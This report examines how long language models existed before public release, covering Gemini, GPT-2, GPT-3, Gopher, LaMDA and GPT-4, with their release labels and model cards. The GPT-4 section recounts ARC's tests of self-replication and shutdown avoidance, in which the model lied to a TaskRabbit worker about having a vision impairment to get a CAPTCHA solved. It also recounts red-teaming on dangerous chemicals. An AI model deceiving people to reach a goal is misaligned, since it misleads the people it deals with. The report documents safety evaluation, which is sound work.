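Some restrictions decide who may use a model. Others are only warnings about how finished it is.

Trusted testers are people or organisations that the developer picks. Google's Fairwind Program, introduced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, gives selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners early access to its models. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders first* (Riley, 2026) reports that the programme opened on 3 September 2026 with a smaller model and had signed up more than 650 organisations by the end of the month. Such testers don't always get the same product as the public. Fairwind members received Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails, an arrangement similar to Anthropic's split between Mythos and Fable.

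With a waitlist, anyone can apply, but the developer decides who gets access and when, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A private preview, which Google also calls a "limited preview", works much the same way for business customers, who typically fill in a form and wait for approval. The list of approved accounts is called an allowlist. Google limited AlphaGenome, its genetics model, to accounts on an allowlist until 17 November 2026.

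A model labelled "experimental" or "preview" may be open to anyone, but the developer can change it, limit its use or withdraw it at short notice. On 26 February 2026, Google announced in its API changelog that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Companies that had built products on the model had 11 days to move to another one before Google shut it down.

Paid tiers restrict access by price. Gemini 4 Carbon, which followed Argon, is available in the Gemini app only to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Developers can instead pay per request. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new models by having them draw a pelican on a bicycle, paid about 20 cents for Carbon's most expensive drawing.

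Finally, developers limit access by country and age. In Google Search, Carbon is available only to subscribers aged 18 or over in supported countries. It requires a personal account and has a daily limit on use.

### A rule for choosing the date

If the question is how long the public waits, the release date should be the first day an ordinary adult in the main markets could use the model by signing up and, if necessary, paying the published price. This test applies whatever the developer calls the release. If the company must approve each person first, the model is not yet generally available.

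If a release date required Google to call a model "generally available", Gemini 3 Pro would count as never released to the public. Google labelled it a preview in the API from its launch to its shutdown. Yet the model went into Search, the Gemini app and Google's developer tools on its first day, 18 November 2025, according to Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The app alone had more than 650 million monthly users.

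The "generally available" label can also come before the public has access. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* apply it to the special cybersecurity versions of Carbon and Neon, although customers need Fairwind approval to use them. Here the label evidently describes how finished the product is, not how many people can use it.

Other questions need other endpoints. The first outside user is the right one for questions about secrecy, because from that day the developer is no longer the only organisation that can find out what the model does. (A confidentiality agreement may still stop the others from talking.)

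The date of first outside access is often hard to establish. When Google announced Argon, it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, so officials may have had the model before the Fairwind members did. "First outside access" therefore usually means the earliest access with a known date, and the true date could be earlier.

The date when paying users first got access matters for commercial questions, such as when a model began to earn money or take customers from a rival. Even this date can depend on which paying users are counted. Subscribers to Google's paid Gemini plan could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025, while developers who wanted to pay for heavier use had to wait for the public preview on 4 April.

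The label matters to a business that can't risk losing a model on 11 days' notice. For such a business, the release date is the day the developer commits to keeping the model stable.

A comparison between models should use the same endpoint for all of them. Dating Gemini 2.5 Pro by its label and Argon by its first outside user would add 12 weeks to the first model's wait and take 13 days off the second's, which could make it seem that Google had become much faster.

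### Gemini 1.0 to 2.0

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the company's developer conference on 10 May 2023 that Gemini was still in training. By September, according to press reports, a small group of companies had an early version. On 6 December, Google announced Gemini in three sizes (Ultra, Pro and Nano) and put Pro into its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. Developers got access to Pro through the API a week later.

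At first, Bard with Gemini Pro was available in more than 170 countries, but not in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Whether 6 December counts as general availability therefore depends on which markets count as the "main markets". It is reasonable to use that date for the world as a whole and a later date for Europe. A regulator measuring how long Europeans waited should use the later date.

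In December 2023, only selected customers, developers and safety experts could try Ultra, the largest size. The public could use it from 8 February 2024, through a paid subscription. Gemini 1.0 therefore has two release dates, two months apart, and the later one applies to Ultra, the only size at the frontier.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most gradual release of the series. Google opened a private preview on 15 February 2024, a week after Ultra's release, and a public preview for developers on 9 April. Subscribers to the paid Gemini app got the model in mid-May, and developers got the generally available version later that month. By the rule above, the release date is 9 April, since anyone in a supported country could then open a developer account. A reader who counts only app users as ordinary customers would choose the mid-May date.

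With Gemini 2.0, Google began giving the public immediate access to unfinished models. It released 2.0 Flash to developers and app users as an experimental model on 11 December 2024, and made it generally available on 5 February 2025. The larger 2.0 Pro came out as an experimental model that same day but never became generally available. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its model cards, states in a footnote that 2.0 Pro was "released as an experimental model only".

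### Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. The public preview for developers followed on 4 April, according to Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, a copy of Google's release notes from that month. On 17 June, Google declared the model generally available.

The version that received this label in June was not the one people had used in March, because Google had replaced the model twice in between, in May and in early June. The public's wait for the March version ended in March. Measuring to June gives the wait for a different snapshot and includes time spent on further training.

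Gemini 3 Pro followed in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, both as previews open to everyone from the first day. Gemini 3.1 Pro still had "preview" in its name almost nine months later, in mid-November 2026.

In May 2026, Pichai said that a major model would come in June, as Mills (2026) recalls in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Most observers expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 21 July, SiliconANGLE reported that Google said partners were testing 3.5 Pro ahead of a broader release. By the end of September, Google had moved on to Gemini 4 without releasing 3.5 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Pro therefore reached outside users but not general availability, so its interval is censored.

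Google returned to a restricted release with Gemini 4 Argon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that capabilities at Argon's level required "a phased approach", and Google limited the model to Fairwind members for 13 days before opening it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 13 October. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that consumers got access through both the Pro and Ultra plans, while Willison mentions only the $100 plan. Either way, the release date is 13 October, because any paying developer could use the model from that day.

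Google released Carbon to what it called "a subset of cyber defenders" in late October, and to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 10 November. Hydrogen followed on 12 November and Neon, a mid-priced model, on 18 November. Google reversed the order it had used for Argon, releasing Neon's version for vetted cybersecurity users on 23 November, five days after the public one.

The table gives three endpoints for each of the main models. Dates up to March 2025, and the June date for 2.5 Pro, are those commonly given for these launches. The rest come from Google's notices and news reports from the time.

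| Model | First dated outside access | Open to any customer | Google's "generally available" label | Gap between first and last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | By September 2023 | 6 December 2023 | February 2024 | About 5 months |
| 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | February 2024 | About 2 months |
| 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | Late May 2024 | More than 3 months |
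| 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 5 February 2025 | 8 weeks |
| 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 5 February 2025 | Never | No end |
| 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 12 weeks |
| 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Never | No end |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | Not by mid-November 2026 | More than 8 months |
| 3.5 Pro | By 21 July 2026 | Never | Never | No end |
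| 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
| 4 Carbon | Late October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | About 2 weeks |

For the models from 2.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro, the first two columns are identical, so only the label is a problem. For Argon and Carbon, the label matches the rule, and the uncertainty comes from the restricted release. Someone who relied on the label alone would see waits of many months in 2025 and almost none in late 2026, even though Google had become slower to give the public access after the first outside users.

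### When the model cards appeared

A model card's date is most informative when compared with the day people could first use the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between these dates led to a public dispute.

Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had launched 2.5 Pro two weeks earlier without a model card. Critics believed this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international AI summit in 2024. At the White House, Google and other companies had promised to publish reports on significant new models when they released those models to the public.

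Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered 2.5 Pro an experimental release and would publish a model card once the model was generally available. Google therefore did not think the release that triggered its promise had happened yet.

Google's short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the public first got the model and two months before general availability. Google promised a detailed technical report, but only after the 2.5 series became generally available, and a spokesperson told Fortune that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family".

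Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card meagre. He also worried that "once per model family" might mean no separate test results for versions that Google had trained further for special purposes, such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave quite differently from the original model. Google now sells cybersecurity versions of its Gemini 4 models.

The critics had the better argument, because the risks of a model come from people using it, and people were using the March version in March. Tying reports to the label would also have meant that Google never owed the public a report on Gemini 3 Pro a few months later, because that model never received the label. Google's position has some merit, since a company that replaces an experimental model every few weeks would find a long report out of date soon after publishing it, and Google did replace the March version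 twice by June.

Google did not apply its 2025 argument to Gemini 3 Pro. Its model card was last updated on 18 November 2025, the day the model launched, so the card must have existed by then. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons, came out the same month. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also dated the day that model launched.

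The list of cards is less helpful for other models because it gives only the date of each card's latest update. For 2.5 Pro, it shows 27 June 2025, ten weeks after the card was published. Argon's entry shows 13 October 2026, the day the public got the model, so the public had a card that day. The list doesn't show whether the Fairwind members had one on 30 September, because Google may have updated an earlier version.

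### Dates that Google has not given

Google has never announced the day it finished pretraining or post-training any Gemini model, or when its staff began to use one widely.

The best substitutes for an end-of-training date are two statements that Gemini was still being trained. Pichai said so in May 2023, and Google said on 21 July 2026 that its "most ambitious pretraining run yet", in SiliconANGLE's paraphrase, was under way for Gemini 4. The second statement is better evidence because it refers specifically to pretraining. Pichai also told investors in July 2026 that Google was training Gemini 4, according to IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊证实Gemini 4已投入训练，有望年底发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, but "training" might have included later stages.

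Since training ended at some point after each statement, the statements set an upper limit on the wait.

| Model | Still in training on | Longest possible wait to first outside access | Longest possible wait to any customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 10 May 2023 | About 4 months | 30 weeks |
| 1.0 Ultra | 10 May 2023 | 30 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 4 Argon | 21 July 2026 (pretraining) | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

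Both limits depend on assumptions. In 2023, Pichai did not say which size of Gemini he meant. If only Ultra was still in training, Pro could have been finished earlier and gone unreleased for more than 30 weeks. The limit for Argon holds only if Argon came from the run Google described in July, which its name suggests but does not prove.

An upper limit depends on when an executive happened to mention the training, so the drop from 39 weeks to 12 doesn't show that Google's wait fell. If Pichai had said nothing in May 2023 and had told a conference in October that Gemini was still in training, the limit for Ultra would have been about four months.

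For the models between 1.0 and 4, the evidence is weaker still. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google DeepMind's model card for a smaller model from August 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some areas the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, "in line with the Gemini 3 Model Family". Google DeepMind appears to have refreshed older training data. Gemini 3 Pro's training could have ended at any time in the ten months between January 2025 and its release.

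Argon is the only Gemini model with useful public evidence of internal use before release. On 30 September, Doshi told Mills that Google staff had been testing the model "in recent weeks", and that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. Riley reported that thousands of employees were already using it. Some teams had used it for large engineering projects, such as translating the more than 800,000 lines of code at the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system into another programming language.

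If "recent weeks" means at least two, wide internal use had begun by mid-September, about four weeks before general availability. It is very unlikely to have begun before pretraining ended, so it probably began 4 to 12 weeks before general availability. This range is speculative, because the lower bound relies on an imprecise remark and the upper bound on the assumption about the July run. The interval would be 2 to 10 weeks if measured to when the first Fairwind members got access.

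## Intervals before ChatGPT: GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind's and Google's research models

Before OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, developers often announced a large language model in a research paper, which could come out months before anyone else could use the model. For some of these models, the developer published the training dates but never released the model. Google, by contrast, announces when it releases a Gemini model but not when it finished training it.

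### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published its test results in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but declined to release the model, out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk.

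What OpenAI released that day was a version with 124 million weights, less than a tenth of the full size. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August, according to the timeline that Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give. The full model came out on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day. (OpenAI at first counted the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older documents can seem to describe different models.)

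OpenAI has not said when GPT-2's training ended, but it must have been before the announcement, which included the full model's test results. The full model therefore existed for at least 264 days, or almost nine months, before the public could use it. This is a lower limit, unlike the upper limits for Gemini, and the true interval could be weeks or months longer.

#### What OpenAI wanted to find out

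In February, OpenAI said it wanted to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences of such models before many groups had one. By May, it was considering more specific questions before releasing the 355-million-parameter version: how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how soon other groups would publish similar models, and whether anyone was misusing the version already out. It admitted it was still unsure about some of these.

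From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with outside partners, so GPT-2's restricted release began about six months before its full one. Four universities and institutes eventually took part. Their contract, summarised by Solaiman and colleagues, required them to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. These terms were fairly mild, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outsiders with early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets access.

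#### What it reported in November

OpenAI published five findings with the full model:

- People found its text convincing. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's output a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one.
- Extremists could adapt it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions that wrote propaganda for four ideologies.
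- Software could recognise its text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.
- Researchers lacked agreed standards for studying bias in such models.

Two of these findings gave little reassurance. OpenAI's case for release rested mainly on the lack of misuse and on the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91, since withholding the larger model would prevent little if the public already had one almost as persuasive. The evidence on misuse was weaker than it sounds, because for nine months the public had only the smaller versions. OpenAI's monitoring also relied on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it could easily have missed a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

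By then, OpenAI could achieve less by waiting because other groups had built similar models. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy, but two students at Brown University published a similar model that month. The public could therefore get a model like the full GPT-2 after about six months, although OpenAI took almost nine to release its own. In November, OpenAI said that others had released larger language models since August, and that it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The last few months of the wait are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was.

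Some researchers considered the policy a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still found no standard time frame for staged releases. In one staged release it describes, Stability AI put its image generator Stable Diffusion online in 2022 but withheld the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

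### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in late May 2020. The paper describes web data gathered from 2016 to 2019 but doesn't give the date training ended.

The best evidence comes from a study of energy use. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) lists when each of several models "ran". It gives a month for every Google model but only a year, 2020, for GPT-3. It also gives a training time of 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. This looks like a calculation rather than a record, because the formula for a run's length gives exactly that figure:

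3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.28 million seconds ≈ 14.8 days

OpenAI supplied the number of operations and the measured speed of a chip, but the study doesn't list the number of chips among OpenAI's measurements. With half as many chips, the run would have taken a month.

The writer gwern gave a conflicting date in a comment on Robert_AIZI's LessWrong post *GPT-4* (2023), saying from memory that OpenAI had stopped training GPT-3 around December 2019. A study that used OpenAI's own measurements is better evidence than a recollection three years later, though the study gives only "2020", so the two dates could differ by only a few weeks. By the rule for stating ranges, GPT-3's pretraining ended between 1 January and late May 2020 (likely).

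#### The private beta and the waitlist

OpenAI is usually said to have opened its API on 11 June 2020. It called the release "a private beta rather than general availability". Developers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each product built on the model before it could launch. Reddit and Quizlet were among the first users. A separate programme for academics began with very few researchers, although tens of thousands had applied by September.

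OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021). Under the rule used for Gemini, this is the date of general availability, more than 17 months after the private beta began.

November 2021 is a better date than 2020 for public access to GPT-3 itself, though the public could use some systems built on it in 2020. VentureBeat described the model as publicly available since 2020 and reported that by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using it in more than 300 apps. People using those apps were using GPT-3, but only for what each app did and only after OpenAI had approved the app. An ordinary person still couldn't put an arbitrary request to the model.

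General availability came about 18 to 23 months after pretraining ended. The first outside users got access somewhere between two weeks and just over five months after it ended. The uncertainty about when training ended is the same for both intervals, but it is a much larger share of the shorter one.

There is also some evidence of internal use for GPT-3. When OpenAI launched the API in June 2020, it said that many of its own teams were already using the API for their research. Wide internal use therefore began at least 17 months before the API opened to the public in November 2021. During that time, OpenAI added models that followed instructions better, so the public could use improved versions of the model its staff had started with.

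### Gopher

DeepMind, Google's London AI company, published nothing about its Gopher model for a year after training it. Gopher has 280 billion weights, more than GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, and Gopher's model card gives December 2020 as the model's date. The paper appeared in December 2021.

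These figures place the end of Gopher's pretraining between 9 and 31 December 2020 (confident), an unusually narrow range. A run of 920 hours takes at least 38 days, so even if DeepMind started on 1 November, it could not have finished before 9 December. Unlike Llama 2's, Gopher's knowledge cutoff would have been a good guide to when training ended, because DeepMind collected the model's web pages and code in November 2020, within weeks of that date.

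Gopher's model card lists DeepMind's researchers as the main intended users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly." Gopher therefore remained internal and has no release date from which to calculate a training-to-release interval.

For most of 2021, outsiders also underestimated the frontier, whether they judged it by the models they could use or by the papers they could read. Gopher was already a year old when Rae and colleagues published its results, yet it beat the best published results for language models on about 81% of the tasks where they could compare them. The comparison included work published during that year.

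### LaMDA and Bard

Google's conversational model LaMDA took longer to reach outsiders than GPT-3 did. Google demonstrated LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting people register for AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few narrow demonstrations. On 21 March 2023 it opened Bard, a chatbot running on a lightweight version of LaMDA, to people in the United States and the United Kingdom. These dates are the commonly reported ones and are likely correct.

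Bard came 22 months after the announcement, but that figure measures the project's progress better than the wait for one model. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion weights that Google pretrained for 57.7 days on 1,024 of its own chips, using slightly more computation than GPT-3 needed. The paper doesn't say when the training took place. It also says this version of the model is not final and calls it a recipe for making "LaMDAs". The model Google demonstrated in 2021, the one in the 2022 paper and the one in Bard may be three different models with the same name.

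Bard's opening in March 2023 wasn't general availability either, because people had to join a waitlist. By the time Google dropped the waitlist on 10 May 2023, it had moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2. LaMDA therefore never became generally available under the rule used for Gemini. An interval measured from LaMDA's announcement to Bard's general availability would combine dates from two different models.

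### What the cases have in common

The table also lists Meena, an earlier Google chatbot model. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Google trained it in December 2019. Google published a paper about Meena the next month but never released the model.

| Model | End of pretraining | First public description | First dated outside access | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
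| GPT-2, full size | Before 14 February 2019 | 14 February 2019 | May 2019 | 5 November 2019 |
| Meena | December 2019 | January 2020 | None | Never |
| GPT-3 | January to late May 2020 | Late May 2020 | June 2020 | 18 November 2021 |
| Gopher | 9 to 31 December 2020 | December 2021 | None | Never |
| LaMDA | Unknown | May 2021 | August 2022 | Never |

Publication dates were a poor guide to when the public could use a model. Google described Meena within weeks of training it, and DeepMind described Gopher a year after training it, but neither company released its model to the public. OpenAI published its papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 long before it let everyone use the models.

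Long waits were common in these years, though some models came out quickly. Google trained T5, a model with 11 billion weights, in September 2019 and let anyone download it the following month. By 2020 the most capable models were harder to get. In the same comment, gwern recalled that everyone else with a model competitive with GPT-3 was keeping it unreleased, which fits what DeepMind and Google later published. Anthropic also had a first Claude model in 2022 but did not release it that year.

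For models before ChatGPT, the average time from the end of training to release leaves out every model without a release date. In the table, only GPT-2 and GPT-3 would remain, with waits of at least 9 and 18 months and an average of at least 13.

The other three models had already gone unreleased for longer than that when ChatGPT came out. Meena had been unreleased for 35 months and Gopher for 23, and 18 months had passed since Google announced LaMDA. Even if all three had become available that day, the average for the five models would have been more than 20 months. The method leaves out the longest waits because they were so long, which makes the period look faster than it was.

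Gopher belongs in this report because the subject is how long a capable model can exist before the public can use it, and a model that its developer never meant to release is the clearest case. A study of how quickly companies turn models into products could reasonably leave Gopher out, since DeepMind built it for research and never planned to sell it.

Even the average of 20 months leaves out models that nobody outside the companies heard about. Gopher is included only because DeepMind chose to publish a paper about it. The groups that told OpenAI in 2019 that they had replicated GPT-2 did not have to publish anything, and OpenAI did not name them all.

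## GPT-4: from August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI disclosed the month in which GPT-4's training ended, whereas outsiders had to work this out for GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the model "finished training in August of 2022", and the public got access to it on 14 March 2023. Later reports of much shorter testing at OpenAI use this interval as their baseline.

The dates are fairly secure. It is less clear what exactly OpenAI had finished in August and how long the wait was, since OpenAI has said both six and eight months.

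| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-3.5 |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 "finished training"; OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts to test it |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which runs on GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of its new Bing, which runs on an early version of GPT-4 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's staff test the launch version by attacking it |
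| 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers get GPT-4 for text; OpenAI opens an API waitlist |
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI opens the GPT-4 API to existing paying developers |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI announces image input for ChatGPT subscribers |

### Six, seven or eight months

The public waited 225 days (7.4 months) counting from 1 August, or 195 days (6.4 months) counting from 31 August. OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on GPT-4 and its launch plan since early August. This favours the longer figure, but only slightly, because a company can start planning a launch before training ends.

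OpenAI said in its launch post that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model. Three weeks later, it said in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that the work had taken "more than 6 months" after training finished. Six months is a fair figure if the alignment work began in September, and "more than 6 months" is true if it began on any day in August.

The eight-month figure comes from the system card, which said at launch that OpenAI had spent eight months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". Later copies say six months and add a footnote explaining that some safety work, such as testing earlier checkpoints, began before that. Eight months before the launch was mid-July 2022, so counting from any date in August gives less than eight full months. OpenAI may have counted every calendar month from August to March, which makes eight, or it may have included the tests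 of earlier checkpoints. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because the footnote accounts for the two-month difference between the versions.

OpenAI kept editing the card after the launch. The copy on its website mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator that came out months after GPT-4, and records the test on 10 March. The copy in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes neither, so anyone citing a date from the card should note which copy it came from.

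### What OpenAI did in the interval

The GPT-4 System Card compares GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released. Between the two, OpenAI had outsiders look for faults and then trained the model further, partly on what they found.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. It eventually engaged more than 50, from fields including nuclear risk and education. On questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, they found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, although many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use. One tester connected the model to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking suppliers, and it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug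 was harmless, but the same steps could find alternatives to a dangerous compound. After tests like these, OpenAI collected extra training data to make the model refuse requests for help with making dangerous chemicals.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown. ARC ran the model inside a simple program that let it execute code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

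ARC concluded that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune those versions, and it did not have access to the final version released to the public, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

OpenAI post-trained GPT-4 mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same question, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings. It then used the predictions as the reward for training GPT-4.

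For GPT-4, OpenAI added a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering ones it knew to be safe. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to sort the answers into types, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that looked almost the same, to check that GPT-4 did not refuse those too.

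GPT-4 also produced some of the training data used to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It answered a question, listed the hallucinations in its answer and rewrote the answer without them. OpenAI repeated this until the model found no more hallucinations, up to a limit of five times, and used the original and corrected answers as a training pair.

OpenAI reports these results for the launch version:

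- It was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.
- It followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical questions, 29% more often than GPT-3.5.
- On a set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, it produced such text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.
- It scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding made-up facts about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding made-up additions to a text it had been given.

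These improvements are large, but they are all measured against GPT-3.5. They combine the effect of a better base model with the effect of the months after August, so they don't show how much GPT-4 itself improved in those months. To compare the early and launch versions of GPT-4, the card mostly gives pairs of answers to the same prompt, which OpenAI says it chose to illustrate particular problems.

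GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The large gap appeared after post-training. But on multiple-choice exams, the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average. So by the end of August, OpenAI already had a model with most of the ability that impressed people in March. Over the following months, OpenAI made it more truthful and much easier to use, and taught it when to refuse.

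### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI said it spent the six months on safety work partly because it worried that GPT-4 would intensify the race between AI companies and weaken their safety standards. It called this acceleration risk and recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests to estimate it. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

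A further six months would have meant launching around September 2023, but OpenAI launched in March. The card doesn't date the exercise, so OpenAI could have asked in 2022, when it planned an earlier launch, and then waited a little longer because of the answers, but there is no evidence that it did.

OpenAI doubted the value of quiet publicity because its recent launches had shown that keeping quiet has a limited effect when people can easily try a new capability themselves. But it gave no reason for rejecting the longer delay, a strange omission given that it had commissioned the forecast. The best evidence that concern about acceleration affected the timing is OpenAI's statement that it was one reason for the work already done.

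### What "finished training" meant

One reading is that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and held it back for seven months out of caution. OpenAI encouraged this reading in April 2023, when it wrote that it had "waited over 6 months to deploy GPT-4" to better understand the model's benefits and risks.

On the other reading, only pretraining ended in August, and OpenAI needed most of the next seven months to turn the base model into an assistant it could sell. The system card's wording allows either reading. Just after giving the August date, OpenAI explained that it often trains GPT models in two stages, the second being fine-tuning with human feedback, so "finished training" could reasonably cover both.

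Elsewhere, though, OpenAI used "training" to mean pretraining. In the technical report, it describes predicting GPT-4's final loss soon after "the run started", and registering predictions for a coding test "before training completed". Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said in an interview for *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023) that OpenAI spent about six months after pretraining on fine-tuning GPT-4 to be safer and easier to use.

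Lowe also told Kahn that some of the feedback used in this work came from ChatGPT's users. This is the strongest evidence that GPT-4-launch could not have been finished in August 2022, because it learned partly from data that did not exist until after ChatGPT's public release on 30 November. Friends and family had tried ChatGPT earlier, but Lowe's remark seems to concern the public product.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the months between GPT-4's training and its release in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He too dated the end of training to August 2022. He said the first versions fine-tuned to follow instructions were so good that "everyone got really excited", but they hallucinated a lot, sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs" and were not "quite ready for prime time". OpenAI's researchers forgot about chat for a while, then combined their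 instruction-following data with their chat data.

GPT-4's pretraining likely ended in August 2022, though identifying that stage as pretraining depends on employees' remarks. Post-training of the launch version likely ended between 30 November 2022, a date that depends on Lowe's remark, and 10 March 2023, when OpenAI tested that version. OpenAI therefore had the finished launch version for between 4 and 104 days before the public did, which could have been anything from a normal final check to a substantial delay.

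#### How much of the wait was caution

The finished version could not have come out in August, but OpenAI might have released a worse one before March. Schulman's description of the first fine-tuned models is consistent with this. A less careful company might have sold one of them in the autumn with a warning, and ChatGPT had many faults when OpenAI launched it in November.

The history of GPT-3.5, a weaker model, suggests that GPT-4's seven-month delay was not unusual. Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022. OpenAI released it as ChatGPT at the end of November, 10 or 11 months later, though it had no earlier chat product to build on. OpenAI had also released another instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT, so the wait for that technology was a little shorter.

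It is also hard to separate safety work from product work. A company that wants to sell a chatbot to businesses has commercial reasons to stop it inventing facts and insulting customers, and OpenAI used the same training method for this as for refusals. OpenAI could therefore truthfully describe the same six months as either safety work or product development. Some of the red-teaming, particularly ARC's tests, had little commercial purpose, but OpenAI did much of that work alongside the training, so it may not have delayed the release.

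#### The evidence from Bing

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, gave the public access to an early version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI did. When it introduced its new Bing search engine in February, Microsoft said the built-in chatbot ran on an unnamed "next-generation" OpenAI model that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. *OpenAI's 'next-generation' AI model is behind Microsoft's new search*, a TechCrunch report reposted on OpenAI's forum, quotes this description.

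On 14 March, after OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft confirmed that the model behind the new Bing was GPT-4. GeekWire quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that anyone who had used the preview "in the last five weeks" had already experienced an early version. Windows Central's *GPT-4 was just announced, and Microsoft confirmed that it powers the new Bing* quotes him as saying six weeks. Five must be right, because the preview opened on 7 February, exactly five weeks before 14 March.

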